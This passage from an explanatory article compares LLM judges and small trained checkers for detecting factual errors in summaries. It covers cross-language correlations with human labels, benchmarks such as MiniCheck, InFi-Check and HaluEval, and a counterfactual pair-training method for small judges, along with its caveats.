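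Judges' agreement with human labels also varies by language. Min and colleagues compared four models' ratings with human labels on 1,200 English and 1,050 Chinese summaries. The documents came from six domains, including news, medical papers, government reports and meetings. These are the Pearson correlations for faithfulness, their term for factual consistency.

| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
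| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 0.41 |

Every model did worse in Chinese. Noisier labels probably don't explain this, because the human annotators agreed slightly more in Chinese (an alpha of 0.61) than in English (0.55). GPT-4o translated the Chinese documents from the English ones, and another model and native speakers checked the translations, so unnatural wording may have contributed. Annotators agreed much more on news (0.67) than on medical papers (0.46), so a judge's score in a specialist field reflects less reliable labels as well as harder texts.

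A model's ability to write good summaries is only a rough guide to its ability to judge them. The two had a correlation of 0.71 in this study, but it covered just four models. The FACTS benchmarks, which Google DeepMind (2025) expanded in December 2025, test models' own answers rather than their judgments of other answers. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores for grounding, which is how well those answers keep to a document, of 69.6% for GPT-5 and 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro.

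### Small models trained to check facts

In 2024, MiniCheck, a checker with 770 million parameters trained on synthetic examples, matched GPT-4 at 1/400 of the price, according to *What is Factuality & Hallucination Detection?*. A later version with 7 billion parameters, trained on data from Llama 3.1 405B, once led the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, according to *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. By November 2026, general decision models held the top five places.

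Small models remain much cheaper. Hobbs and Hinson cite RAIM, a September 2026 study that combined the verdicts of ten open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. The combined judge scored about 2.9 points below a frontier judge on eight benchmarks, at about a 64th of the price.

Training can also teach distinctions that a prompted model handles badly. *InFi-Check* (January 2026) compares two small trained checkers with larger prompted models on its own test set. The trained checkers had balanced accuracies of 93.7 and 93.5 at detecting whether a text contained an error, against 90.0 for GPT-4o, 89.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 87.3 for o3. The gap was much wider when the models had to name the type of error. For errors in how statements relate to each other, the trained checkers were right more than 91% of the time, GPT-4o 51% and DeepSeek-V3.2 15%. These scores probably overstate the accuracy of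 all the models, since GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored only 76.7 and 78.2 on FRANK's human labels.

The most recent training method uses pairs of answers that differ in whether they meet the standard. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues published it in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (October 2026). They argue that ordinary labelled examples differ in so many ways that a small model cannot easily learn which difference decided the label.

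1. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes a second answer to the same question that should get the opposite label, while changing as little else as possible.
2. DeepSeek-R1 compares the two answers in both orders. The program keeps the pair only if both verdicts match the intended labels.
3. LoRA trains Qwen3-8B on single answers and on pairs together. In each case the model writes a reason before its verdict.
4. After training, the judge sees one answer at a time.

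For the Charney article, such a pair might be "Charney was ousted last year" and "Charney was cleared last year". The two sentences are equally fluent and differ only in the verb, so the model has to learn from it.

They trained separate judges for six standards. The table gives macro-F1 for hallucination, using HaluEval.

| Judge | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompt only | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, LoRA on single answers | 94.9 |
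| Qwen3-8B, LoRA on single answers and pairs | 99.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, prompt only | 91.0 |
| GPT 5.6, prompt only | 87.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompt only | 80.9 |

Training on single answers needed only 396 labelled items, each with two written reasons, to beat the best prompted model. But the training examples came from the same source as the test items, and ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false ones, so the judge may partly have learned to recognize how ChatGPT makes things up. Its score of 99.6 on HaluEval does not show that it would find nearly every error in summaries from other models. The results also come from a single training run per setting, and the study does not measure running costs or test a soft prompt on the same data.

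For a varied mix of documents and a modest number of claims, the November 2026 scores give little reason to train a judge. A strong model with a plain instruction does about as well as anything on the leaderboard, and it may catch more errors if asked to list them. Training makes more sense when there are enough claims for price to matter, or when the application needs a standard that models misapply, such as rejecting details that are true but missing from the source. In the second case, the training labels should first be rechecked sentence by sentence, because a few hundred examples are enough to teach a model the annotators' mistakes too.
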